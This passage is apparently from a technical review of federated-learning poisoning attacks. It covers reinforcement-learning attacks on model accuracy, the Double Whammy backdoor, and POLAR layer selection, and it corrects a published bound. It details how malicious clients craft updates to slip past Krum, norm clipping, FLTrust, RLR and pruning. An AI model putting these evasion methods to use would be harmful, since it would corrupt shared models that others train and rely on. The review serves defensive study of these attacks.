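Under Krum, the learned attack had its largest advantage over the one-round attacks when few clients were malicious. With 5 per cent of clients malicious, it reduced accuracy to 68.9 per cent, while the one-round attacks left accuracy above 99 per cent. With 20 per cent malicious, all three one-round attacks also brought accuracy down to 69 or 70 per cent, so the learned attack did almost no better.

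### An independent test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, tested the attack again while evaluating their own defence. They also used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and drew ten per round, but they trained for only 500 rounds and mostly with a higher learning rate. They trained the attack policy in advance and did not update it during the attack. The table gives the model's final accuracy in per cent. For MNIST, "similar" means that all clients drew their data from the same distribution, and "different" means that q was 0.5.

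| Dataset | Attack | Krum | Median | Clipped median | Norm clipping | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar | Learned | 68.8 | 27.5 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 73.0 |
| MNIST, similar | LMP | 94.6 | 11.4 | 93.3 | 19.4 | 96.2 |
| MNIST, different | Learned | 15.6 | 15.6 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 43.8 |
| MNIST, different | LMP | 92.6 | 10.3 | 92.0 | 9.9 | 94.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Learned | 56.3 | 9.4 | 63.0 | 46.0 | 61.5 |
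| Fashion-MNIST | LMP | 79.4 | 10.0 | 77.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 |
| EMNIST | Learned | 3.1 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 17.0 | 24.0 |
| EMNIST | LMP | 81.4 | 43.3 | 82.9 | 0.1 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LMP | 72.8 | 10.2 | 60.5 | 13.9 | 73.1 |

Wang and colleagues' MNIST results under the clipped median, 42.5 and 55.5 per cent, are close to the original 50 per cent, but their results under Krum differ from the original ones. Li and colleagues saw accuracy collapse under Krum whether or not clients' data differed, while Wang and colleagues measured 68.8 per cent on MNIST when clients' data were similar. All of Wang and colleagues' Krum figures for the learned attack, except the one for CIFAR-10, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that they tested the model on very few images. With 32 images, a figure near 69 per cent would have a standard error of about eight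 points, far too small to explain a gap of almost 60. The fixed policy may explain part of the gap, since Li and colleagues had found large differences between policies.

FLTrust did much worse than in its original experiments, with an accuracy of 24 per cent on EMNIST. Wang and colleagues say their attacker knows such things as the model structure, loss function and learning rate, but do not mention the root data, so it is hard to tell which of the original tests to compare this result with.

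LMP did more damage than the learned attack in five of the 25 comparisons, all under the plain median or norm clipping. Li and colleagues had tested these two defences only together, because the combination was stronger. Their conclusion that the learned attack consistently beats one-round attacks does not extend to each defence on its own.

### Time and hardware

Li and colleagues assumed that the server waits 72 seconds per round, so 1,000 rounds take 20 hours. For the three datasets of small greyscale images, their attackers used one NVIDIA P100, a graphics card from 2016, and spent up to two hours reconstructing data and up to eight hours training the policy. The two phases overlapped. Simulating a round with ten clients took about 0.05 seconds, so the 80,000 simulated rounds against Krum took little more than an hour. Most of the remaining training time presumably went into searching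 for bad models and updating the policy.

For CIFAR-10 and its larger network, policy training alone took about 20 hours. On that hardware, an attacker who began with the first round would finish training the policy just as the server finished federated training. In the experiment, however, the attack started in round 100, two hours into the assumed schedule. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore evidence about a trained policy, but it does not show that an attacker could train one in time. Li and colleagues expect that simulating many clients and training runs in parallel would shorten the process considerably. A newer graphics card or a slower server would also help the attacker.

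Once the policy is trained, the attack takes little time to run. Against the clipped median on MNIST, it took 5.8 seconds per round, compared with 7.7 for LMP and 0.25 for IPM. On CIFAR-10, it took 6 seconds and LMP took 30. Against Krum, the policy could directly choose the gradients for the network's last two layers, so no search was needed and the time fell to half a second.

### The theorem on estimation errors

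The attacker trains in a simulator built on estimated data, so the best policy there may not be the best one against the real server. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss this causes. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in the real system, π* the best policy for the real system, and π̃ the best policy for the simulator. Then

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ 2Hεδ[(L + Lv)Lzη + 2L].

The symbols have the following meanings.

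- H is the number of attack steps.
- ε is the fraction of clients that are honest.
- δ is an upper limit on the distance between the estimated pool and any honest client's data. It uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one has to move the examples of one dataset to turn it into the other. If every pixel pattern in the pool is off by 0.1, the distance is at most 0.1.
- L limits how fast the loss changes when the model or the example changes.
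- Lz limits how fast the gradient changes when the example changes.
- η is the server's learning rate.
- Lv limits how fast the best total reward still achievable changes when the current model changes.

The theorem covers a much simpler system than the experiments. It assumes that the server takes a plain average over all clients, without subsampling, and that each honest client uses one example per round. In the experiments, the server used robust rules and drew ten clients, who trained on batches of 128. The theorem also requires a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have. Li and colleagues expect the analysis to extend readily to more general settings. That is far from obvious for Krum, because the proof requires two almost identical models to stay so after a round, and Krum may select a different client's update for each.

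Two of the assumptions also conflict. L exists only if the slope of the loss has an upper limit, but the slope of a strongly convex function grows without limit away from the minimum. *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption* (2018) makes the same objection to classical proofs about stochastic gradient descent. The theorem can therefore hold only if the parameters stay within a bounded region. Without that bound, an attacker could also raise the loss arbitrarily high under plain averaging by sending one enormous update, so no best attack would exist.

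### Two errors, and a repair

To bound Lv, Li and colleagues ask how far apart two models can be after a round in which the clients use the same examples and the attacker sends the same updates to both. Let κ be the largest possible ratio of the new distance to the old one. They derive

κ ≤ ε · max(|1 − ηα|, |1 − ηβ|) and Lv ≤ L(1 + κ)(1 + κ + κ² + … + κᴴ⁻¹),

where α and β are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. If the learning rate is small, the maximum is at most 1, so κ is at most ε. The series then adds up to at most 1/(1 − ε), which gives

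Lv ≤ L(1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

The bound grows quickly as the share of malicious clients falls. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, ε is 0.8 and the bound is 1.8L/0.2 = 9L. With 5 per cent malicious, it is 1.95L/0.05 = 39L.

The bound on κ is wrong, however. A counterexample is a model with a single parameter w and the loss (w − z)²/2, for which the gradient is w − z and both curvatures are 1. Suppose that two of ten clients are malicious, η is 0.01, and two copies of the model start a distance of 1 apart. Each honest gradient differs by 1 between the copies, so the average differs by 0.8, and the server's update brings the copies closer by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The new distance is 0.992, but the formula allows at most 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792. The error arises because the proof divides the old model into equal shares, one per client, and then drops the malicious clients' shares along with their updates.

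One can obtain the correct ratio from an identity that Larsson and Michelusi (2025), in *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, call the mean Hessian theorem. For a smooth, strongly convex function f, the gradients at two points x and y satisfy

∇f(y) − ∇f(x) = A(y − x),

where A is a matrix whose eigenvalues here lie between α and β. Larsson and Michelusi prove this for functions that are differentiable only once, whereas Li and colleagues assumed two derivatives. Applied to the average of the honest gradients, it gives

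κ ≤ max(|1 − ηεα|, |1 − ηεβ|).

As the learning rate shrinks, this approaches 1, not ε, so the bounds of 9L and 39L do not follow. With κ = 0.992, the same series gives a bound of about 249L for a long attack.

A second error concerns how the loss of attack performance grows with the attack's length, H. Li and colleagues set η in proportion to 1/√H, a common choice for convergence, and conclude that the loss is of order δ√H. This would be right for the first term in the brackets if Lv stayed below a fixed limit, because H times 1/√H is √H. But the second term, 2L, does not contain η, so its contribution to the bound, 4HLεδ, grows in proportion to H rather than √H.

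The telescoping rewards offer a way to repair both errors. The 2L appears because the proof adds up errors in the estimated loss before and after every round. In the real system and in the simulator alike, though, the rewards add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, so the errors in between cancel. The initial loss is the same for both policies and drops out of the comparison. Two kinds of error remain:

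1. The simulator may misjudge the final loss by up to εδL.
2. In each round, wrong data may shift the simulated model by up to ηLzεδ relative to the real one. If the learning rate is small enough that κ is at most 1, later rounds do not enlarge the shift, so it changes the best achievable final loss by at most L times its size.

Adding up H such shifts and the final misjudgement, and doing so once for each of the two policies, gives

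J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ 2εδL(1 + HLzη).

With η proportional to 1/√H, this is of order δ√H. So the rate Li and colleagues claimed is correct under their assumptions, although their proof does not establish it. By the same reasoning, Lv is at most 2L, whatever the share of attackers.

With 900 attack steps, η = 0.01, ε = 0.8, δ = 0.1, and L and Lz set to 1 for illustration, the repair lowers the bound from about 302 (the published formula with Lv = 9L) to 1.6. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so a bound of 302 would be useless to an attacker. The repair also changes how the bound depends on the honest share, ε. Li and colleagues' rate contains the factor ε/(1 − ε), which rises from 4 to 19 when the share of attackers falls from 20 to 5 per cent. In the repaired bound the factor is just ε, which rises from 0.8 to 0.95, so having fewer attackers barely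 increases the harm that poor estimates do to the attack.

If clients' datasets differ, even a perfect estimate of the pool would not bring δ to zero, because any single pool is at least half the distance between two clients' datasets away from one of them. The theorem also compares policies that are each optimal in their own system, whereas a real attacker has whatever policy TD3 has found so far, and that policy chooses only two numbers per round. Neither bound covers the losses from unstable training or from compressing the actions.

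## Reinforcement learning for backdoors

A backdoor attacker has to raise backdoor accuracy, keep main-task accuracy high, and make the backdoor survive any repairs the server makes to the finished model. In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, presented at a workshop on backdoors at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, Li and colleagues adapt the learned attack on overall accuracy to these goals. The attacker still trains a policy in a simulator and then uses it against the real server, but with a new reward and new actions.

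### A reward for two tasks

The attacker's goal, as before, is to minimise F′(w) = λF(w, U) + (1 − λ)F(w, U′), the weighted loss on clean and triggered data. If the server draws at least one malicious client in round t, the attacker receives the reward

rₜ = −F′(h(wₜ₊₁)),

where h is the server's post-training defence. In all other rounds the reward is zero.

In the attack on overall accuracy, the reward was the change in the loss, so only the final loss mattered. Here the reward in each attack round is −F′, so the attacker gains by planting the backdoor early. Suppose two attacks both bring F′ down to 0.4 in four attack rounds. In the first, F′ is 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and the rewards add up to −2.3. In the second, it is 1.8, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.4, and the rewards add up to −4.7. With a reward based on changes in the loss, both attacks would have the same total.

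The rewards no longer telescope, and Li and colleagues discount them with γ = 0.99. If the discount applies once per round, as in their formula, the first 100 rounds carry 63 per cent of the total weight, and a reward 500 rounds away has less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The policy is therefore optimised mainly for roughly the next hundred rounds, although the simulated training runs last 500.

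Rounds without malicious clients earn zero reward, so maximising the total reward is not quite equivalent to minimising the discounted F′ over all rounds, although Li and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. With 5 malicious clients among 100 and ten drawn per round, 58 per cent of rounds have no malicious client. The reward therefore measures the backdoor only when a malicious client has just refreshed it. Honest training between attacks still affects the total, because it weakens the backdoor from which the next attack starts.

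This gives a planner a reason to prefer backdoors that fade slowly. Suppose one update would raise backdoor accuracy to 90 per cent, but each round of honest training would remove 30 per cent of what is left. Another would raise it to only 70 per cent, but each honest round would remove just 5 per cent of what is left. A myopic attacker would choose the first update, but after two honest rounds its backdoor accuracy would fall to 44 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the second. In the experiments, attack rounds are about 2.4 rounds apart on average, so the policy mainly has to cope with short gaps.

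### Surviving the server's repairs

In the simulator, the attacker applies the post-training defence to a copy of the model after every attack round and computes the reward from the repaired copy. Training then continues from the unrepaired model, as it would on the real server.

Suppose two updates both leave the main-task loss at 0.6, and λ is 0.5. The first lowers the backdoor loss to 0.1, but pruning would raise it to 3.0. The second lowers the backdoor loss only to 0.4, and pruning would raise it to 0.5. Without pruning, F′ is 0.35 for the first update and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks better. With pruning, the values are 1.8 and 0.55, so the second is better. The policy learns to avoid backdoors in units the server would remove.

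Reinforcement learning suits this purpose because it only needs the value of the reward. An attacker using gradient descent would need to know how a small change in the parameters affects the repaired model. This is hard to calculate for a repair step such as pruning, which either removes a unit or keeps it.

### Two steps and six numbers

As in the attack on accuracy, the policy can't set millions of parameters directly. Its state is the model's last two hidden layers and the number of malicious clients sampled. Its action is six numbers that control a procedure Li and colleagues call the Double Whammy Backdoor Attack.

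1. **Local search.** The malicious client adds the trigger and the false label to a share ρ of its data. It trains the current global model on this mixture for E steps, with batch size B and learning rate η, and obtains a malicious update u. A first policy chooses these four numbers.
2. **Model crafting.** The client also trains on clean data only, which gives an honest update g. In each layer, it finds the α per cent of parameters for which u and g differ most and replaces each uᵢ by uᵢ − β(uᵢ − gᵢ). A second policy chooses α and β.

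The first step builds the backdoor, and the second can make the update less conspicuous. At β = 0 the malicious update is unchanged, and at β = 1 the selected parameters take their honest values. Suppose a layer has four parameters, with u = (0.9, −0.2, 0.05, −0.5) and g = (0.2, −0.1, 0.05, 0.3). At α = 50 the client selects the first and the last. At β = 0.5 it moves both halfway towards their honest values, so it sends (0.55, −0.2, 0.05, −0.1). The distance to the honest update falls from 1.07 to 0.54, but this weakens the backdoor wherever it depends on those two parameters.

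Li and colleagues compare model crafting to Neurotoxin, which also restricts the parameters that can carry the backdoor. Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. Model crafting instead selects parameters by how much the malicious update differs from an honest one, which mainly helps against filters.

All malicious clients in a round use the same six numbers. They can also add a little random noise so that their updates do not look too similar.

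### Training the two policies in turn

The malicious clients build the simulator using only their own data, without reconstructing other clients' data. Because they are white-box attackers, they already know everything else the simulator needs, so they can finish training the policies before the real server starts. The simulated honest clients train on the attackers' images, which total 3,000 for MNIST or 2,500 for CIFAR-10 when there are five malicious clients.

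This works well in Li and colleagues' experiments because every client's data come from the same distribution. If clients held different kinds of images, the data from five of them might not represent the rest well. *Meta Stackelberg Game*, a later paper with two of the same authors, does not resolve this question, because its main text gives a default of q = 0.5, at which clients' data differ considerably, while its appendix describes the default data as identically distributed.

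The learning algorithm, TD3, trains the local-search policy for 10,000 steps with the crafting policy fixed, then trains the crafting policy for 10,000 steps with the local-search policy fixed. The full cycle runs four times. If one step is one round, the 80,000 steps amount to 160 simulated runs of 500 rounds.

Under Krum, policies trained in turn reached a backdoor accuracy of nearly 100 per cent. A single policy that learned all six numbers together for the same 80,000 steps reached only about 80 per cent. One likely reason is that the best disguise depends on how aggressively the client trains, and if both change at once, one cannot tell from the reward which change helped. Li and colleagues say joint training had not converged after 80,000 steps, so the test shows which method learns faster, and joint training might catch up with more steps. Training in turn could get stuck if more aggressive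 training and a heavier disguise help only when combined, because changing one policy at a time would then bring no gain.

In *POLAR*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the attack needs too much computation to be practical in federated learning. Li and colleagues do not report how long training took, but they used an NVIDIA P100, as in the attack on accuracy. An attacker who knows the system in advance can train before the server's first round.

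### Backdoor accuracy during the attack

In the experiments, 100 clients trained a small network on MNIST for 500 rounds or ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 rounds. Five of the clients were malicious, and the server selected ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify a 1 with the trigger as a 7, or an aeroplane with the trigger as a truck. Each goal covers only one class of image. Dao and colleagues point out that researchers more often require the model to give the attacker's label to triggered images from every class.

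The main baseline was ordinary backdoor training in the style of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but without model replacement. Under Krum and the median, the learned attack reached a backdoor accuracy of about 100 per cent within 100 rounds and stayed there, with main-task accuracy similar to that under the ordinary attack. The ordinary attack's backdoor accuracy fluctuated with the server's random selection of clients and never reached the same level. The server receives only about 50 malicious updates in 100 rounds, and just one in most attack rounds. A lone malicious client has no similar updates from other attackers to improve its Krum score, so its update has to be close to the honest ones.

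Norm clipping slowed the learned attack but did not stop it. The learned attack reached about 100 per cent backdoor accuracy after 220 rounds, while the ordinary attack's backdoor accuracy rose slowly and never passed 50 per cent. Main-task accuracy was also higher under the learned attack.

Li and colleagues give a default clipping threshold of 0.05 in the main text and 0.02 in the appendix, so it is unclear how tight the clipping was. At 0.05, one malicious update among ten can move the model by at most 0.005, so about 110 malicious updates in 220 rounds can move it by at most 0.55. At 0.02, the limit is 0.22. The tighter threshold would make the result more impressive, but it would also make the comparison with the projected attack of Wang and colleagues less fair, because Li and colleagues ran that attack with a radius of 0.05. The server would leave its updates unchanged at a threshold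 of 0.05 but could shorten them to 40 per cent of their length at 0.02, which projection is meant to prevent.

The projected attack outperformed DBA in these tests, and also outperformed the ordinary attack under Krum and the median. The learned attack outperformed all three. DBA's backdoor accuracy stayed low throughout, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to each malicious client choosing a fragment of the trigger at random.

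In tests of post-training defences, the server used plain averaging during training and then applied neuron clipping or pruning. Both defences lowered the ordinary attack's backdoor accuracy, but neither stopped the learned attack. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) also found both defences vulnerable on CIFAR-10 once the attacker had trained against them.

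In *Meta Stackelberg Game*, Li and colleagues extended this finding to combined defences, including FLTrust followed by neuron clipping. That combination had limited ordinary backdoor training to about 11 per cent backdoor accuracy, the same as with no attack, but it was vulnerable to a learned attack when the attacker knew about the defence. Combining a robust aggregation rule with a later repair is therefore not enough if the attacker can train an attack against both. These later experiments used only the local-search step, so model crafting may not be essential, but nobody has published a direct comparison of the attack with and without it. All three papers also share two authors.

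### Durability after the attack stops

In another test, the malicious clients attacked only during the first 100 rounds, and the server used plain averaging with no post-training defence. All the attacks reached about 100 per cent backdoor accuracy during those rounds. At round 300, after 200 rounds of honest training, the learned attack's backdoor accuracy was still 80 per cent. It was below 40 per cent for ordinary backdoor training, Neurotoxin and Anticipate, which simulates a few future rounds.

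Li and colleagues credit the long-term objective for the backdoor's durability, because the policy learned from simulations of how the system would behave later. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the reward is zero whenever no malicious client takes part, so a backdoor that lasts after the attackers leave adds no reward. The policy may still have learned to build durable backdoors because they survive the short gaps between attack rounds. But fewer than one in 200 attack rounds are followed by a gap of ten or more rounds, so the simulations contained almost nothing like 200 rounds of honest training.

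Stronger updates could also explain the result. Plain averaging does not penalise long updates, and the policy could lengthen its updates by choosing more training steps or a higher learning rate. The ordinary attack did not use model replacement, which would have strengthened it. Two backdoors can both reach 100 per cent accuracy even if one would survive a much larger change to the model. To test whether planning explained the result, Li and colleagues would have had to compare attacks with updates of equal length.

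The timing may also have put some rival attacks at a disadvantage. All the attacks began while the model was untrained, and backdoors planted that early tend to disappear soon. This difficulty counts in favour of the learned attack, but the ranking might change for attacks on a nearly finished model.

### Planning or tuning

The learned attack has better settings than rival attacks, can change them from round to round, and chooses them for their long-term effect. Only the last of these is planning. Li and colleagues describe their key novelty as using reinforcement learning to optimise settings that earlier attackers had fixed by hand.

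Settings alone could account for much of the learned attack's advantage under norm clipping. By default, each client in the experiments takes one training step at a learning rate of 0.05. Li and colleagues list no other number of steps for the ordinary attack, so its malicious clients presumably also took one. Late in training, the gradient might have a length of 0.2, and one step would then produce an update of length 0.01. If the server's clipping threshold is 0.05, that is only a fifth of the length the attacker could send. An attacker who takes more steps can use the full length every time without planning for later rounds.

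Research on other backdoor attacks supports the point. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, reviewed 15 papers and found that malicious clients' settings varied widely, with between 1 and 15 passes over their data per round. In the original experiments on A3FL, the attack that keeps adjusting its trigger, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it constant at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79 per cent. Carefully choosing all the honest clients' settings cut the lifespan by up to 98.6 per cent and main-task accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. Changes in settings can thus have effects as large as the gap between 80 and 40 per cent in the durability test. Lachnit and Karame did not test the learned attack, but they did test attackers who tuned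 their own settings in response, and well-chosen settings for the honest clients still limited the damage.

The published ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method) compare two values of λ, two ways of training the policies, and attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. They do not separate the effects of planning and tuning, but two more controls would help. The first is an attack with constant settings, chosen by searching the same simulator for the same number of simulated rounds. Its improvement over the ordinary attack would measure the benefit of tuning. The second is a policy trained with γ = 0, which adapts to the current model but ignores later rounds. Its improvement over constant settings would measure the benefit of adapting, and any further improvement from the full attack would be due to planning.

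Planning probably contributes least to the success against neuron clipping and pruning. That success depends on including the repair in the reward. A myopic attacker could also account for the repair by testing each candidate update on a repaired copy of the model, much as the LP Attack tests its models on a simulated filter.

Errors in code are another reason to be cautious about comparisons between attacks. Dao and colleagues found that most of the backdoor attacks they examined add the trigger after preparing the image for the network, whereas a real attacker would have to put it in the original image. Neurotoxin's original evaluation used the same data to train and test the backdoor. When Dao and colleagues corrected an error in A3FL's code that allowed impossible pixel values, the attack became much weaker. They did not test the Double Whammy attack, and no independent group appears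 to have reproduced its results. Li and colleagues gave every attack the same random draws of clients, which makes their comparison fairer but does not show how much the results depend on those draws.

### The weight on the main task

An attacker using reinforcement learning still has to choose λ by hand. Li and colleagues used 0.5 by default, 0.4 against the median and 0.375 against Krum. At 0.375, the backdoor loss counts five-thirds as much as the main-task loss in the attacker's objective.

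In a test with neuron clipping, Li and colleagues set λ to 0, which removed main-task accuracy from the reward. Backdoor accuracy rose further, but main-task accuracy became much worse, and such a model would probably fail inspection. Finding a good λ takes a long time because the attacker has to train new policies for each value. They suggest setting a minimum for main-task accuracy instead and letting the policy maximise backdoor accuracy within that limit, but they leave this for future work.

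### Training against the wrong defence

The attack relies on knowing how the server combines updates. In a test by Li and colleagues, the attacker assumed plain averaging with no later repair, but the server used norm clipping, and the attack failed.

Their explanation is that the policy had learned to send aggressive updates, which the real defence could easily filter out. But norm clipping only shortens updates. If an update of length 5 counted in full in the simulator and the real server shortens it to 0.05, it moves the model only a hundredth as far. The policy also keeps receiving states in which the backdoor has barely begun to form, and it has learned to respond to them with more large updates. An attacker who knew about the clipping would look for the most effective update of length 0.05, which may point in a different direction from a long update that has been shortened.

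This was an extreme mistake, because the attacker prepared for no defence at all. Li and colleagues did not test smaller errors, such as knowing that the server clips updates but having the wrong threshold, or expecting the median when the server uses the trimmed mean. An outsider who has studied a commercial system is more likely to make such errors. Li and colleagues propose that a black-box attacker should train against the strictest defence it considers likely, so that its updates also get past weaker ones, and should keep adjusting the policy using feedback from the real server. However, the real server gives the attacker few chances to learn, which is a problem the simulator was meant to avoid. Malicious clients take part in about four rounds in ten, so a 500-round run gives them around 200 chances, compared with 80,000 steps in the simulator.

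## Learning which layers to poison, and adapting to unfamiliar systems

An attacker who trains a policy against the wrong defence may fail completely, as the learned backdoor attack did against norm clipping. POLAR, which Yu and colleagues proposed in October 2025, gives the policy the much smaller task of choosing which layers of the network to poison. Each malicious client learns its policy from its own model and data, without a simulator or knowledge of the server's defence.

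### Sampling sets of layers

POLAR builds on the LP Attack, which swaps layers one at a time and ranks them by how far backdoor accuracy falls. Yu and colleagues argue that this ranking doesn't account for how layers work together. For example, if either of two layers can carry the backdoor, swapping just one doesn't lower backdoor accuracy, so both rank low. Testing every combination would solve this, but a network with 20 layers has about a million combinations.

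POLAR samples combinations instead. Each layer l has an adjustable number θₗ, and the client poisons the layer with probability

pₗ = 1/(1 + e^(−θₗ)),

which is one half at θₗ = 0 and rises with θₗ. In each round, a malicious client takes the following steps.

1. It trains a clean model from the current shared model, then trains a copy of it on triggered data to get a fully poisoned model.
2. It draws 50 sets of layers, including each layer with its probability pₗ.
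3. For each set, it copies the poisoned versions of those layers into the clean model and measures backdoor accuracy on its own data.
4. It adjusts every θₗ so that the more successful sets become more likely.
5. After ten repetitions of steps 2 to 4, it poisons every layer whose probability exceeds a threshold and submits the result.

Write B(Sₖ) for the backdoor accuracy with layer set Sₖ and B(all) for that of the fully poisoned model. The reward for the set is

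rₖ = B(Sₖ) − B(all),

and the client minimises the loss

L = −Σₖ Σₗ rₖ · [Sₖₗ log pₗ + (1 − Sₖₗ) log(1 − pₗ)] + λ Σₗ log pₗ,

where Sₖₗ is 1 if set k contains layer l and 0 if it does not. The first part comes from REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that makes each sampled choice more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The second part is a penalty that pushes all the probabilities down, so that the client poisons few layers. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes θₗ by

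η · [Σₖ rₖ(Sₖₗ − pₗ) − λ(1 − pₗ)].

Suppose the fully poisoned model has a backdoor accuracy of 90 per cent and every pₗ is 0.5. The 25 sets that contain a certain layer near the output reach 85 per cent, and the 25 without it reach 15 per cent. The rewards are therefore −0.05 and −0.75, and their sum in the formula is 8.75. With Yu and colleagues' settings, λ = 10 and η = 0.01, the penalty subtracts 5, and θₗ rises by 0.0375. It rises even though all the rewards are negative, because only the difference between sets with the layer and sets without it matters on average. For a layer that makes no difference, the rewards cancel, and the penalty alone lowers its probability from 50 to about 36 per cent after ten steps.

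Yu and colleagues write that the penalty also stops the client from choosing no layers at all. But log pₗ falls without limit as pₗ approaches zero, so the penalty pushes the client toward choosing no layers, and only the reward keeps any layer in the set. The penalty also depends on the number of layers, not their size, although a large poisoned layer can move an update much further from the honest ones than a small layer.

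### A search within each round

POLAR's algorithm solves a bandit problem, which requires no planning, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a Markov decision process that learns from the server's feedback. The client measures the reward before it sends anything, and neither the reward nor the loss includes the model that the server then produces or whether the server accepted the update. The policy is a list of probabilities that does not depend on the current model, and sampling a set of layers does not lead to a new state in which the client must choose again.

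POLAR is therefore more myopic than the learned backdoor attack would be with a discount factor of zero. That attacker would still maximise the backdoor in the next shared model, whereas a POLAR client maximises it in the model it is about to submit. Only the values of θₗ may carry over between rounds, which would save the client from restarting its search. It is unclear whether they do, because the published pseudocode resets them to 0.5 at the start of every search.

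The server can still influence the search through the model it sends out. Once the shared model contains the backdoor, a client's clean model may contain it too, so all sets of layers score about equally well. The penalty would then dominate, which may partly explain why POLAR poisoned fewer and fewer layers as training went on.

### POLAR against the rule-based attack

In the main experiments, ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round for 200 rounds. The clients' data differed, with q = 0.5. The next table gives backdoor accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten rounds. For the LP Attack, it includes both the results Zhuang and colleagues published and those Yu and colleagues got when they reran it. RLR (robust learning rate) is a defence in which the server compares the signs of the clients' changes to each parameter and moves the parameter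 the opposite way if too few clients agree. The small network has five layers and classifies Fashion-MNIST, while the other two networks classify CIFAR-10.

| Network | Defence | LP Attack, original | LP Attack, rerun | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Multi-Krum | 75.93 | 41.48 | 83.43 |
| VGG19 | RLR | 89.24 | 67.32 | 89.23 |
| VGG19 | FLAME | 60.72 | 59.60 | 75.80 |
| VGG19 | FLTrust | 65.44 | 62.14 | 77.51 |
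| ResNet18 | Multi-Krum | 90.12 | 87.94 | 91.24 |
| ResNet18 | RLR | 82.14 | 80.64 | 90.55 |
| ResNet18 | FLAME | 90.15 | 93.03 | 92.71 |
| ResNet18 | FLTrust | 71.52 | 84.30 | 88.20 |
| Small network | Multi-Krum | 74.94 | 77.85 | 76.73 |
| Small network | RLR | 0.00 | 0.03 | 11.55 |

POLAR beat the rerun of the LP Attack in 18 of 21 comparisons, which covered three networks, each tested with six defences and with plain averaging. Its largest gain, on VGG19 under Multi-Krum, was 42 points over the rerun but only 7.5 over the LP Attack's original result. On VGG19 under RLR, POLAR only equalled the original result. Under Multi-Krum, the server kept four of the ten updates per round in both experiments, so a stricter filter does not explain why the LP Attack did so much worse in the rerun.

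Under Multi-Krum, the server accepted 49 per cent of POLAR's updates on VGG19, compared with 39 per cent of the LP Attack's and 13 per cent of those from ordinary backdoor training. On ResNet18 the figures were 75, 68 and 4 per cent, and on the small network 99, 66 and 0. A server that kept four of ten updates at random would accept 40 per cent, so POLAR's updates did only slightly better than chance on VGG19. Its ten-point advantage over the LP Attack there seems too small to double backdoor accuracy, so POLAR probably also chose layers that carried the backdoor better once accepted.

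Yu and colleagues also report acceptance rates for RLR. POLAR's rates were 97 per cent on VGG19, 93 per cent on ResNet18 and 34 per cent on the small network, compared with 86, 88 and 0 per cent for the LP Attack. These rates are hard to interpret because RLR works on single parameters and does not accept or reject whole updates.

On the small network under RLR, POLAR's 11.55 per cent is close to what random guessing among ten classes would give, and ordinary backdoor training did slightly better at 16.33. Zhuang and colleagues had already got past RLR on this network with a variant of their attack in which the client reverses its own update, so that the server's reversal restores it. Backdoor accuracy reached 66 per cent. POLAR can't produce this attack because it only selects which layers to poison. The variant failed on VGG19 and ResNet18, where RLR did not reverse the poisoned parameters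 and the client's reversed updates left backdoor accuracy below 1 per cent.

The acceptance rates also show that exactly one of the ten clients in each round was malicious. If clients had been drawn at random from the same population, about a third of rounds would have had no malicious client. Yu and colleagues also tested less frequent attacks on ResNet18. When the attacker took part only every fifth round, POLAR remained effective under RLR and Multi-Krum, but the LP Attack lost almost all its effect under RLR.

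POLAR's loss has no term to protect main-task accuracy. Accuracy under POLAR was usually close to that under the other attacks, but on VGG19 with the FLAME defence it was only 51.8 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent under the LP Attack. The experiments also leave out the attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), although the two papers share seven authors.

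Exhaustive search did about as well as learning. On ResNet18, Yu and colleagues had a client test every pair of layers. When clients' data differed, the search reached a backdoor accuracy of 91.2 per cent under RLR and 87.3 per cent under Multi-Krum, compared with 90.6 and 91.2 per cent for POLAR. The search took 789 seconds and POLAR took 327, though another of their tables gives POLAR's time as 127 seconds. Learning saves computing time, and it would save more on deeper networks, which have far more combinations of layers to test.

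### Setting the penalty

POLAR's results depend heavily on λ, the weight of the penalty. Yu and colleagues varied it on ResNet18 under RLR.

| Penalty λ | Backdoor accuracy (%) | Layers poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.24 | 8 |
| 5 | 85.58 | 8 |
| 10 | 90.55 | 5 |
| 20 | 37.75 | 5 |

Without a penalty, POLAR did worse than the LP Attack's 80.64 per cent, so sampling and REINFORCE alone did not improve on the fixed rule. At λ = 20 the attack collapsed, although the client still poisoned five layers. In the earlier example, a penalty of 20 would subtract 10 from the reward term of 8.75, making even the layer that carries the backdoor less likely to be chosen. The client may then poison the wrong five layers.

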